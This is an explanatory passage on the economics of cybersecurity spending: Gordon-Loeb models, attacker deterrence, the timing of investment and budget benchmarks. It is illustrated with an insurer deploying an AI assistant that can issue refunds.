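The number α measures how effective the spending is. With α = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the probability, and halving it again takes another $200,000.

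The insurer wants to minimise its spending plus the expected loss that remains, which is z + vL/(αz + 1). One more dollar adds 1 to the first term and takes αvL/(αz + 1)² off the second. The two are equal when (αz + 1)² = vαL, so the best amount to spend is

z* = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

The first dollar spent on security saves vαL. If that is less than one dollar, the formula gives a negative number and the best amount to spend is zero.

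### The insurer's budget at each stage

Suppose v is 0.5 and α is 0.00001 at every stage, and that a breach would cost $0.4 million at stage A, $4 million at stage B and $8 million at stage C. These figures are invented. The last row adds a new class of attack that raises v to 0.8.

| Situation | Expected loss with no extra spending | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
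| Stage A | $200,000 | $41,000 | $141,000 |
| Stage B | $2 million | $347,000 | $447,000 |
| Stage C | $4 million | $532,000 | $632,000 |
| Stage C, new attack class | $6.4 million | $700,000 | $800,000 |

The possible loss grows twentyfold between stages A and C, but the best budget grows only thirteenfold, because of the square root in the formula. Residual risk still more than quadruples, even for an insurer that follows the rule perfectly. Keeping it at the stage A level would require a stage C budget of about $2.7 million, most of which would save less than it cost.

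The new attack class justifies spending another $168,000 on security. If the insurer kept its budget at $532,000, the remaining expected loss would be about $1,012,000 instead of $800,000, so the extra spending reduces the expected loss by about $212,000.

Growth alone can also make extra security spending worthwhile when it wasn't before. Suppose v were only 0.2. At stage A, the first dollar spent would save 80 cents, so the insurer should spend nothing extra. At stage C, with the same model and the same breach probability, it should spend $300,000.

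### When money buys less protection

A new class of attack is likely to lower α as well as raise v, because the controls on the market were designed for other attacks. The next table keeps v at 0.8 and L at $8 million and progressively lowers α, making security spending less effective.

| α per dollar | Saving from the first dollar | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | $64 | $700,000 | $800,000 |
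| 0.0000025 | $16 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
| 0.000000625 | $4 | $1.6 million | $3.2 million |
| about 0.00000016 | $1 | nothing | $6.4 million |

As α falls, the best budget rises and then falls, because a lower α has two opposite effects. When spending is very effective, a small budget removes most of the risk, so the insurer has little reason to spend more. When spending is somewhat less effective, more risk remains at any given budget, which makes further spending worthwhile. But each dollar also removes less risk. Eventually even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the best budget falls to zero. With this formula, the budget peaks at a quarter of the initial expected loss, here $1.6 million.

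The bottom row of the table has the largest risk and a security budget of zero, so a low budget is not a sign of low risk.

At that point, the insurer should reduce L, the possible loss, by lowering its refund caps and letting the assistant access fewer records. Gordon and Loeb's formula doesn't include this option because it treats L as fixed. If those limits cut the possible loss from $8 million to $2 million, the expected loss falls from $6.4 million to $1.6 million, whatever α is. The limits are worth having if they cost the insurer less than $4.8 million in inconvenience and lost business. If even a small loss is unacceptable and no control works, the insurer should not let the assistant issue refunds at all.

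Low values of α are quite plausible for language models, because spending on a filter may achieve almost nothing against an attacker who adapts to it.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

People often cite the model for a simpler rule, that a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. Gordon and Loeb proved this for two families of formulas. One raises the bottom of the fraction to a power β, giving v/(αz + 1)^β. The best budget is then at most (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss. This ceiling is 25% when β is 1, as in the insurer's case, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as β grows. The other family is v^(αz + 1), and its ceiling is 1/e. Gordon and Loeb add that the best budget is usually well below the ceiling.

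Lelarge, in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), and the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov independently extended the rule to every formula whose logarithm is convex in z. Under such a formula, each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

Some controls break that condition. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed a formula in which the breach probability is v(1 − z/b)^k until spending z reaches a fixed sum b, and zero after that. The last dollars then remove a larger share of the remaining risk than the first ones. With k just above 2 and b equal to the expected loss, the best budget is close to 50% of the expected loss. Willemson showed that a slightly altered version satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. If he also dropped a condition on the curve's smoothness,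 the best budget could come close to 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, acknowledges that the rule fails in such cases.

The exceptions matter for AI agents because the longest-lasting defences tend to be among them. A half-finished permission check may protect almost nothing, since an attacker can use any tool it does not yet cover. Finishing the check closes that route. Suppose the insurer's expected loss is $4 million, and a $3 million redesign would remove 95% of it. The redesign would prevent $3.8 million in expected losses, so the insurer should buy it, but a manager who applied the 37% rule would turn it down because it costs 75% of the expected loss.

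The two families also give different results for very vulnerable systems. With v/(αz + 1), a higher v always justifies at least as much spending. With v^(αz + 1), the best budget can rise with v and then fall to zero. For a loss of $8 million and α = 0.00001, it is about $1.2 million when v is 0.8, $2.7 million when v is 0.95, and nothing when v is 0.99, where the first $100,000 only lowers the breach probability from 99% to 98%. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. This could be right for a very weak old system. But a later paper, Willemson's *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that under v^(αz + 1) no amount of money could stop an attack that is certain to succeed today, which doesn't match any real threat. An insurer facing a powerful new attack could get a budget of millions of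 dollars or nothing, depending on the formula.

### Making an attack not worth the effort

Gordon and Loeb also hold the threat fixed, so attackers don't try less when the insurer improves its defences or more when it gains customers. Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker respond. The defender first decides how fast to find weaknesses and how fast to repair systems after a successful attack. The attacker sees both choices, then decides how much effort to put into searching for weaknesses.

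Majumdar and Chavan write v for the attacker's gain. Since v already stands for the breach probability here, the gain becomes g:

- m is the discovery rate, at which the defender finds and removes a weakness before anyone uses it.
- μ is the repair rate, at which it closes off an attack that has succeeded.
- g is what the attacker gains per month while the attack keeps working.
- r is search productivity, the rate at which one unit of effort finds the weakness.
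- c is the cost of one unit of effort.

An attacker who commits effort a finds the weakness at rate ra, and beats the defender to it with probability ra/(ra + m). The attack then works for 1/μ months on average. The expected profit is therefore

(g/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

For a very small effort, ra/(ra + m) is roughly ra/m, so each unit of effort brings in gr/(mμ) and costs c. Further units bring in less. If the first bit of effort doesn't pay, then, none does, and attacking stops being worthwhile when

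mμ ≥ gr/c

Suppose the insurer takes a month on average to find a weakness and three days to repair a breach, so m is 1 and μ is 10 per month. A working attack earns $100,000 a month. One unit of effort is a hired searcher who costs $5,000 and would take two months on average to find a weakness, so r is 0.5. Then gr/c and mμ are both 10, so the insurer's defense is just enough to keep the attacker away.

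Suppose the insurer doubles its customers, which doubles the gain from a working attack and raises the threshold to 20. If AI tools then cut the cost of searching to a quarter, the threshold rises to 80. The insurer is as fast as before, but by Majumdar and Chavan's formulas the attacker's chance of winning the race rises from zero to 29% and then to 65%. To deter the attacker again, the insurer must multiply mμ by eight, for instance by finding weaknesses twice as fast and repairing breaches four times as fast. Adoption and automation multiply each other's effect here, so a team that plans for each separately will underestimate what it needs.

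The condition applies only to attackers who weigh costs against gains. Some of these attackers, such as hostile states, may have a gain (g) too large for any insurer to match.

### When deterrence costs too much

Reaching the threshold may cost more than the attacks would. Majumdar and Chavan explored this with illustrative numbers, in arbitrary units, that they say are not calibrated to real attacks. The defender's discovery and repair rates both start at 1. For each unit of time that an attack works, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 8. Raising the discovery rate by 1 costs the defender 0.6, and raising the repair rate by 1 costs 1.2. They varied the attacker's cost and compared a defender who can improve both rates with one whose repair rate is stuck at 1.

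The table gives the defender's total cost, which is extra spending plus expected loss. Majumdar and Chavan report most of these figures. The totals for an attack cost of 0.25 and the rates for 0.6 follow from their formulas.

| Cost of attacking | Best discovery and repair rates | Total cost | Total cost if the repair rate is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 and 2.40 | 4.10 | 6.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 and 2.30 | 3.71 | 5.73 |
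| 0.6 | 3.65 and 1.83, which deters the attacker | 2.58 | 3.40 |
| 4 or more | 1 and 1, which already deters the attacker | 0 | 0 |

When attacks are very cheap, as in the top row, the defender spends all the extra money on faster repair. The attacker still gets in 73% of the time, compared with 79% when the defender can buy only discovery, but the expected time under compromise falls from 0.79 to 0.30. Spending on discovery alone saves at most 0.02 of the 6.59 total cost that a defender would face with no extra security. Full deterrence would cost 7.8, more than the loss it would prevent.

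When attacks are cheap, attackers search heavily for weaknesses and usually find them before the defender does, even if the defender searches somewhat faster than before. But repairing weaknesses faster shortens every attack that succeeds.

In the row for 0.25, both defenders suffer a breach 58% of the time, but the one with faster repair stays compromised for less than half as long. An organisation that only counted breaches would see no benefit from spending on faster repair.

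This result depends on losses building up steadily for as long as an attack works. Fraudulent refunds roughly fit this pattern, because an insurer that stops them in an hour loses less than one that takes a week. But an attacker stealing records may copy the whole customer database in the first ten minutes, in which case a repair within the hour saves very little. For that kind of loss, limiting how many records one session can reach helps the insurer more than responding faster.

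### Why half-measures can be wasted

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) compares the Gordon-Loeb budget with the best budget against an attacker who responds. In its model, the attacker can make repeated attempts, each costing c and succeeding with probability s, so at least one of y attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker chooses the number of attempts that maximizes expected profit.

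Attacking stops being worthwhile when s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), where c is the cost of an attempt and G is the total gain from a breach. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower s to that level the Price of Deterrence. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs $10,000. The attacker gives up once the chance of success falls below about 9.5%.

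The following table applies Ebel and Mitra's equations to three possible budgets. It assumes each attempt would succeed 75% of the time without extra security, and uses the formula v^(αz + 1) with α = 0.0001, as in that example.

| Budget | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | $92,800 |
| $26,700, the Gordon-Loeb amount | 77% | $103,300 |
| $71,800, the Price of Deterrence | 0% | $71,800 |

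The Gordon-Loeb budget is the worst of the three. It lowers the chance that one attempt succeeds from 75% to about 35%, which would be well worth $26,700 if the attacker tried only once. But the attacker responds by making more attempts, about 3.4 on average instead of 1.9, and still gets in most of the time, so the defender loses most of the benefit.

Ebel and Mitra find that over broad ranges of initial vulnerability the Gordon-Loeb budget is too low, and that the best budget can come close to the whole potential loss. They sort the defender's best choices into "all in" (paying the Price of Deterrence), "some" and "none". In this example, the best choice switches abruptly from all in to none once the initial vulnerability v passes about 0.8, because deterrence then costs more than the expected loss. Above that point, the Gordon-Loeb budget is too high.

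Cheaper attacks can cause the same switch. If an attempt cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the Price of Deterrence at v = 0.75 would be about $150,000, more than the loss itself, so the best budget for preventing a breach would be zero. Ebel and Mitra's defender cannot speed up repairs or reduce the possible loss, so it can only accept the damage. The insurer can do both, and should rely on these options more as attacks become cheaper.

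The sharp threshold probably results from considering only one attacker. Real attackers spend different amounts of effort and money and expect different gains, so a moderate improvement in security would deter some but not others. Half-measures are therefore less wasteful than they appear in the table. Still, a budget that assumes attackers will carry on exactly as before is likely to be too low when retrying takes little effort, as it usually does for an automated attack on a chat assistant.

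### How well anyone knows the inputs

All of these calculations need numbers that few organisations have. Gordon and Loeb derived their model "without using any data", according to *Gordon-Loeb Models*, a set of lecture slides from Colorado State University. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), the University of Maryland school where Gordon and Loeb worked, describes the model as tested and at least partially confirmed in several settings. But Willemson examined one such test, by Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura, which favoured the formula v^(αz + 1) for viruses spread by email. The test compared only Gordon and Loeb's two families of formulas, so another formula might have fitted better, and several could have produced the same measurements. Willemson calls the evidence remote, and the test did not cover AI agents.

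The loss L is hard to estimate because there is no loss to measure when security succeeds. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) also notes a lack of public data on losses. But moderate errors in L add little to the total cost. If the stage C insurer estimated its possible loss at $4 million when it was really $8 million, it would spend $347,000 instead of $532,000, and its total cost would be about 7% above the minimum.

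Omitting a loss from L is a more serious problem. A leak of medical claims may hurt customers far more than it costs the insurer, and an insurer that counts only its own losses will spend less than is best for society. If customers would lose another $4 million, the stage C budget should rise from $532,000 to about $675,000. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the model that includes such losses.

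Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because they assume a risk-neutral firm. Such a firm regards a 10% chance of losing $8 million as no worse than a certain loss of $800,000. But a firm with $5 million in reserves could survive losing $800,000 and not $8 million, so it should spend more than the formula gives or cap its possible loss at an amount it could survive.

The breach probability v is easier to estimate than L because the insurer can pay testers to attack the assistant. But v can change suddenly. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) points out that the original model leaves out the arrival of new technology, so someone has to notice a new attack and estimate v again. Callegaro and colleagues add that security measures go out of date and attacks come in bursts, which affects when to spend as well as how much.

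Effectiveness, α, is the least known of the three. *SECAdvisor* (2023), a planning tool built on the model, requires an estimate of α, which may differ between scenarios, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* states that there is no absolute procedure for estimating it. The guide's example shows how much the estimate matters. An imaginary appliance maker has two databases worth $100 million each, one with an 80% chance of a breach and the other with a 20% chance. The safer database gets $4 million and the more vulnerable one only $3 million, because the guide assumes that spending reduces risk much faster where the weaknesses are greatest. The first $3 million removes nearly all of the larger risk. If spending reduced risk at the same rate for both, the more vulnerable database would get more.

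The insurer can estimate α roughly from its own tests. If spending z lowers the rate of successful attacks from v to s, the formula v/(αz + 1) implies that α = (v/s − 1)/z. For example, a $200,000 control that cuts the success rate from 50% to 20% has an α of 0.0000075. The attacker in the test should adapt to the control, or the test will overstate α. In tests by Ma, Li and colleagues, the filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, which would make α infinite, but it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 52% to 28%. Progent, which limits the agent's tools, lowered it to 7.7%. If both cost the same, Progent's α against adaptive attacks would be nearly seven times PIGuard's. A success rate in a test isn't an annual breach probability, so the comparison between controls is more reliable than the absolute values of α.

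Suppose the insurer estimates from fixed attacks that α is 0.00001 and spends $700,000, but the true value against real attackers is about 0.00000016. The spending reduces the expected loss by only about $630,000, so the insurer is about $70,000 worse off. More seriously, the insurer believes its residual risk is $800,000 when it is about $5.8 million, so it sees no reason to lower its refund caps. The insurer should therefore repeat the calculation with the lowest α that its tests can't rule out before setting a budget. If the best amount to spend is then near zero, it should limit what the assistant can do before buying more protection.

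## Whether to spend before or after attacks appear

The Gordon-Loeb formula gives the insurer a single budget, as if it had to buy every control at once. The insurer can instead buy some controls now and decide on the rest after seeing what attackers do. Proactive spending happens before anyone sees an attack in use, and reactive spending happens in response to one. Reactive spending can cost less when the first breach does little damage, though it tends to look like negligence after a breach.

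### What the first attack teaches

Suppose the insurer can think of 25 ways to attack its assistant and afford ten controls. If it guesses badly, attackers use one of the 15 routes it left open, and some of the ten controls never stop anything. If it waits, it learns from the first attack a route that somebody found worth using, but it suffers one breach in the process.

Böhme and Moore (2010) describe what happened when British banks began to require a PIN instead of a signature for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines that lacked the new checks and to purchases where the buyer never presents the card. Losses from those purchases rose far above the banks' forecasts, and many banks then introduced devices that check a customer's PIN for online transactions. The banks had identified the weakest point in their system but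 misjudged how fast criminals would find the next one.

### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore first presented a model of this process, the iterated weakest link, in 2009. In the model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% a round. There are 25 possible attacks, and for each one the defender can buy a control that blocks it completely. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

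The defender knows what each control costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The estimates rise in $1,000 steps from $15,000 for the cheapest attack to $39,000 for the most expensive. The true costs differ from these estimates by random errors with a standard deviation of σ thousand dollars, so a higher σ means the defender knows less about which attacks are cheap.

In each round, the defender first chooses its controls. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then picks the cheapest attack that no control blocks and carries it out only if it is profitable. If the defender can invest repeatedly, it can block that attack in the next round, and the attacker must consider the next cheapest.

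With σ = 0, the defender needs 11 controls. The 11 cheapest attacks cost between $15,000 and $25,000. The twelfth costs $26,000, more than the attacker would earn from it, assuming the attacker gains what the defender loses. Waiting has no value because the defender has nothing to learn.

The table compares a defender who can invest only once with one who can add controls each round. Böhme and Moore report the return on security spending. The average costs follow from those returns and include both spending and losses.

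| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance:** controls bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with a successful attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Average cost per round | $16,500 | $19,200 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| **Repeated chances:** controls bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with a successful attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Average cost per round | $16,500 | $16,900 | $19,500 | $22,300 |

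A defender with one chance to buy controls responds to slight uncertainty by buying an extra one as a margin of safety. When uncertainty reaches σ = 4, it buys none. Twelve controls would cost about $18,600 a round but prevent only about $8,600 of losses a round on average, because there would still be a 66% chance that one of the other 13 attacks was cheap enough to be profitable. No other number of controls would be worth buying either, since more would cost too much and fewer would leave too many cheap attacks open.

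A defender who can invest repeatedly buys seven controls at σ = 4 and waits to see from attacks which others it needs. Being able to react later makes this defender spend more at the start, because the first controls can be worthwhile even if some of its guesses are wrong.

At σ = 1, the defender who reacts suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the one who buys everything at the start, but pays $2,300 less per round. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy. They may be right, but firms that neglect security would also have breaches that make the news. A firm following this strategy should be able to name the controls it has postponed and say what would make it buy them.

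### Controls with no resale value

A firm often has to pay for a control upfront and can't get the money back if the control proves unnecessary, so the usual conclusion is that it should wait. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to invest later. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this idea to security in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003), proposing a wait-and-see approach in which a firm holds back some spending until it knows more. In *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (2010), Tatsumi and Goto combined real options with the Gordon-Loeb model to study when a firm should invest.

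Suppose researchers publish a new attack, and the insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals will adopt it. If they do, the attack will cost the insurer $250,000 a year for three years. A control that stops it costs $300,000 and has no resale value. Buying the control now prevents an expected loss of $375,000, for an expected net gain of $75,000, so the purchase passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

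Waiting a year is better still. If criminals adopt the attack, the insurer loses $250,000 in the first year, then spends $300,000 to prevent another $500,000 of losses. If they don't, it spends nothing. On average, waiting saves the insurer $100,000 compared with never buying the control.

More generally, let p be the probability that the attack comes, C the price of the control, and L₁ the loss before a reactive control is in place. Waiting saves C if the attack never comes and costs L₁ if it does. If the control would still be worth buying once attacks began, the insurer should buy it early when

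pL₁ > (1 − p)C

In the example, the two sides are equal when L₁ is $300,000. The actual first-year loss is $250,000, so the insurer should wait.

When Böhme and Moore added unrecoverable costs to their model, a defender facing moderate uncertainty bought more controls at the start, which seems to contradict the options argument. This is probably because a control bought late has less time to earn back its price. If the insurer in the example waited two years, it would have to pay $300,000 to prevent $250,000 of losses, so it would never buy the control. Delay mostly wastes part of a control's useful life when a firm is fairly sure it will need the control, but the risk of a useless purchase matters more when the firm is very unsure.

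### When the first loss is the whole loss

In Böhme and Moore's model, a successful attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, or half of what the asset earns in a round, so the defender can afford to learn from several attacks. Fraudulent refunds are similar if the insurer caps them, since it can identify the method, block it and continue operating.

Stolen model weights are different because a developer can't recall a copy once a thief has it, and a control bought afterwards protects only the developer's next model. In the options example, suppose the attack still has a 50% chance of happening and would still cost $750,000 in total, but the whole loss occurs on the first day. Buying the control now still gains $75,000, but waiting gains nothing because no loss remains for a later control to prevent. The best choice therefore switches from waiting to buying now.

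A developer also has to start protecting model weights early because the strongest defences may take years to build. It may never notice a theft, in which case it would learn nothing by waiting. The insurer would suffer an irreversible loss if its customers' claims files were stolen, so it should treat a control that protects those files differently from one that protects refunds.

If criminals try a new attack on a competitor first and the competitor reports it, the insurer learns about it without suffering the loss. This makes waiting more attractive, but waiting fails if every insurer waits for another to go first, or if they share a component and criminals attack them all on the same day.

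The model also fixes the number of possible attacks at 25, so the defender eventually has nothing left to learn. An AI system that keeps gaining tools gives attackers new routes. If one new profitable route opened every round, a defender who only reacted would suffer an attack every round, however many earlier routes it had closed. Buying controls for particular attacks in advance wouldn't help much, because the defender can't list attacks on tools it doesn't yet have. Early money is better spent on controls that also cover future routes, such as a payment limit that applies to every tool. The insurer can also postpone adding a tool.

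Controls also don't always work. Suppose the control in the options example stops only half of the losses. After the first year, it would prevent $250,000 in losses at a price of $300,000, so the insurer shouldn't buy it even if attacks begin, and buying it now would be worse. Half is a realistic figure for a filter, since PIGuard cut successful adaptive attacks by a little under half in tests by Ma, Li and colleagues. When controls are this weak, the insurer should restrict what the assistant can do rather than buy them now or later.

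Finally, in Böhme and Moore's model, the attacker uses one route per round, and the defender can close it before the next. Automated attackers can try many routes at once. An insurer that has left five profitable routes open may learn about them by taking losses on all five in the same week.

### Attacks that come in bursts

Callegaro and colleagues studied a different kind of reaction, in which a firm spends more when attacks become more frequent. Attacks often come in bursts, for instance after somebody discovers a flaw. The researchers represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily makes further attacks more likely. With their main settings, the attack rate per year at time t is

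27 + 9 × Σ e^(−15(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all past attacks and tᵢ is the time of each, in years. There is a base rate of 27 attacks a year. Each attack immediately adds 9 to the rate, an increase that then fades, and on average it triggers 0.6 further attacks directly. The total comes to about 60 attacks in the first year. A breach costs $10,000, security loses value at 20% a year, and the firm can change its spending at any moment.

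The best policy raises spending during a burst of attacks. Its net benefit is 2.6% to 15% higher than that of the best constant rate of spending, with the largest gains for firms that start with little security. Callegaro and colleagues also tested a schedule fixed in advance by a firm that knows the average number of attacks but ignores the bursts. For a firm starting with no added security, reacting to bursts improved on this schedule by only 0.04% to 0.6%.

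Most of the advantage over constant spending must therefore come from a planned change in spending over time. In this model the firm spends more early in the year and less towards the end, partly because the calculation covers only one year and places little value on security that remains afterwards. Getting the average number of attacks wrong is much more expensive than ignoring bursts. For a firm that started with no added security, the best policy did 7.6% to 11.4% better than a plan based only on the base rate of 27 attacks.

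Callegaro and colleagues also report that clustering of attacks changes the best amount for a firm to spend only slightly when the expected number of attacks stays the same. They find that a firm should spend more when attacks cluster more strongly, but in that comparison the stronger clustering roughly doubles the long-run number of attacks, from 33 to 68 a year.

These results don't undermine the iterated weakest link, because an attack in Böhme and Moore's model shows a firm which control to buy. In Callegaro and colleagues' model, an attack shows only that more attacks are likely, which a firm with a good estimate of the average mostly knows already. An insurer that sees a rise in attempts should therefore check what kind they are before it buys more of every control.

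The small gain also depends on new spending working immediately. With these settings, the expected excess over the normal attack rate halves about every six weeks. If the insurer takes three months to approve and install a control, only about a fifth of the excess is left. The parameters are assumed or borrowed from other studies, so they don't describe a particular firm. The model also leaves out the possibility that losses get larger during a burst.

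### Waiting for better technology

An insurer might also postpone spending because it expects better controls next year. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several periods to study the effect of a new technology, such as software that detects unusual behaviour in very large sets of data. The breach probability after spending z becomes

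v/(αz + 1)^(β + d)

where d is 0 with the old technology and 1 with the new one.

With the insurer's stage C figures and β = 1, the new technology reduces the best yearly budget from $532,000 to about $331,000 and the remaining expected loss from $632,000 to about $215,000. At stage A, however, the best budget rises from $41,000 to $59,000, because controls that were barely worth buying are now clearly worth buying. With this formula and β = 1, better technology lowers the budget only if the first dollar spent on the old technology saved more than $4.

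The extension's formula doesn't justify spending less today in expectation of the new technology. Each period's spending affects only that period, so a technology due next year doesn't change this year's best budget. The researchers also didn't test the model on data or simulate it.

For the future to affect today's decision, controls have to last. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, treat them as an asset that loses a share δ of its value each year and ties up money that could earn a return r elsewhere. With β = 1, the best value of controls to own is

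K* = (√(αvL/(r + δ)) − 1)/α

If controls lose all their value in a year and r is zero, this is the original Gordon-Loeb formula.

Suppose the stage C insurer could earn 5% elsewhere. If its controls lose 20% of their value each year, it should own about $1.16 million worth. If it expects a new technology or class of attack to raise that loss to 50% a year, it should own only about $753,000 worth. The initial purchase is smaller, but keeping the controls up to date costs about $376,000 a year instead of $233,000. Rapid change is therefore a reason to avoid a large purchase of filters that may soon be useless, perhaps by renting them instead, but it doesn't make security cheaper to run.

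### When waiting harms other people

Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own costs, and they acknowledge that the best strategy for one firm may harm others enough to require a public response. If the insurer waits until the first attack on its claims files to spend on security, its customers bear much of the harm.

In the options example, the insurer should wait because its first-year loss of $250,000 is below the $300,000 threshold. If its customers would lose another $100,000 that year, the total loss would exceed the threshold, and buying the control early would be better for the insurer and its customers combined. Krutilla and colleagues describe an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model in which the ceiling on worthwhile spending exceeds a firm's own expected loss once the expected harm to others reaches about 1.72 times that loss.

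A firm that waits can also harm others by making attackers richer. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, USENIX Security 2025) studies this effect in a simulation of ransomware, in which criminals block access to a victim's data and demand payment. The simulation has 5,000 defenders, 50 groups of attackers and 200 insurance companies. It bases the defenders' wealth on the finances of large companies, and the ransoms, recovery costs and initial security on industry reports.

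In each round, a defender can invest in security, buy insurance or do neither, and it picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Each attacker is then paired with 100 random defenders. It doesn't know how secure each one is, so it uses an estimate of their average security to decide whether an attack would be profitable and whether it can afford one. If an attack succeeds, the defender pays the attacker a ransom, which the attacker can spend on more attacks.

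With no required minimum for security spending, the defenders lost all their wealth in each of 100 runs. Most spent nothing in the early rounds because that was the cheapest choice for each defender individually. Attackers collected ransoms from weak defenders until they could afford to attack strong ones.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every defender to spend at least a fixed share of its resources on security in each round. A 1% minimum, about what real firms spend, slowed the attackers but didn't stop them. The attackers survived on small, weak targets while the other defenders used up their wealth on security. At 2%, defenders kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total. The average defender could stop more than 70% of attacks by about the tenth round, before the attackers had grown rich, and attacks soon ceased. Higher minimums also stopped the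 attacks but wasted money. Compulsory insurance and insurance sold without profit both made almost no difference.

The defenders that Hastings and Sethumadhavan describe as playing perfectly look only one round ahead. They don't consider that today's ransom will pay for next year's attacks, or that part of today's security will still be useful then. So the 2% rule outperformed short-sighted optimisation. A defender who planned further ahead might have invested earlier without being told to, but would still have had little reason to protect its neighbours.

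A bigger problem for the result is that defenders never earn any money in the main simulation. Most of the inputs are annual figures, so a round is roughly a year, and without a minimum the defenders take about 500 rounds to lose half their wealth. When the researchers let wealth grow by 0.1% a round, attackers still took everything. At 1% or more, the defenders outgrew their losses even though their security fell to zero. Growth of 1% a year is modest for a company. Hastings and Sethumadhavan declined to draw strong conclusions from these runs, and they don't report how the 2% minimum performs with growth.

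The simulation also treats all security spending as one product and doesn't let a breach at one firm spread to another. It covers only ransomware, so it doesn't address prompt injection or stolen weights. Sethumadhavan discloses a significant financial interest in the company Chip Scan. The mechanism is still plausible because criminals do reinvest their earnings. A spending minimum could help if it took effect before they had much to reinvest, but the 2% figure should not be used to set a budget or a law.

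### When to spend early and when to wait

Spending early is better when the first loss would be large or irreversible, when much of it would fall on other people, or when a control takes longer to install than an attack takes to do damage. A control that works against many kinds of attack is also worth buying early, since the buyer doesn't have to guess which one will come.

Waiting makes sense for a control that stops only one kind of attack, particularly if that attack may never come or the control will soon be out of date. But the insurer should wait only if it can detect the attack, survive it and install the control quickly. Otherwise, it should buy the control early or leave out the feature that makes the control necessary.

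The table applies these conditions to purchases the insurer might consider before stage C.

| Control | When to buy it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on which records a session can reach | Before launch | Nobody can undo a leak of claims files. |
| A daily cap on refunds | Before launch | It limits the loss from any trick, including unknown ones. |
| Logs that the assistant can't alter | Before launch | The insurer can't learn from attacks it doesn't see. |
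| A filter for one newly published attack on refunds | When attacks appear at the insurer or a similar firm | Criminals may never use the attack, and the filter may not last. |
| A large multi-year licence for filters | Not yet; rent if needed | Better attacks or better filters may make it obsolete. |

Some early purchases make it safer to postpone others. Suppose the attack in the options example would cost $400,000 in its first year without a refund cap. That is above the $300,000 threshold, so the insurer should buy the filter now. If a cap limits the first-year loss and later losses to $100,000 each, the $300,000 filter is no longer worth buying even after attacks begin, unless its price falls below the $200,000 it could still save.

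## Planning a security budget over several years

The insurer now has a best total for each stage and a rough order in which to buy controls. Many organisations seem to start from last year's budget instead. Among security chiefs at retail and hospitality firms that expected their security budgets to rise in 2026, 37% gave company growth as a reason and 34% gave a typical annual change. Only 20% gave increased risk, and 7% gave an incident.

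### What organisations spend

Those figures come from RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026). RH-ISAC is a membership body where retailers, hotels and restaurants share threat information. RH-ISAC and IANS, a firm that sells research and advice to chief information security officers (CISOs), surveyed 201 CISOs from mid-December 2025. On average, the CISOs spent 0.75% of revenue and 5.8% of the IT budget on security.

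The two averages are inconsistent. The same respondents put IT spending at 3.9% of revenue, so security at 0.75% of revenue would be about 19% of IT spending. RH-ISAC suggests that respondents guessed and that averaging the midpoints of ranges distorted the results. More than half of the firms reported security spending in the lowest range, at most 0.5% of revenue. DIGIT reports that in an earlier survey by IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, security was 10.9% of IT spending in 2025. An insurer could therefore justify very different budgets depending on which benchmark it chose.

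Surveys also give different figures for budget growth. IANS and Artico found that budgets grew by 4% in 2025. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) reports 5% growth, based on 355 CISOs at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports 12% for the same year, based on a March 2026 survey of 302 security leaders. BCG, a consulting firm, ran that survey with GLG, which sells access to industry experts. BCG also uses the results to advise security vendors and their investors, who would welcome fast growth. Over three years, a budget would grow by 16% at 5% a year and by 40% at 12% a year.

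The largest recent survey, PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), polled 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries between May and July 2026. Of the security and finance leaders, 84% expected their cybersecurity budget to grow. PwC sells cybersecurity services, and its report recommends outside providers.

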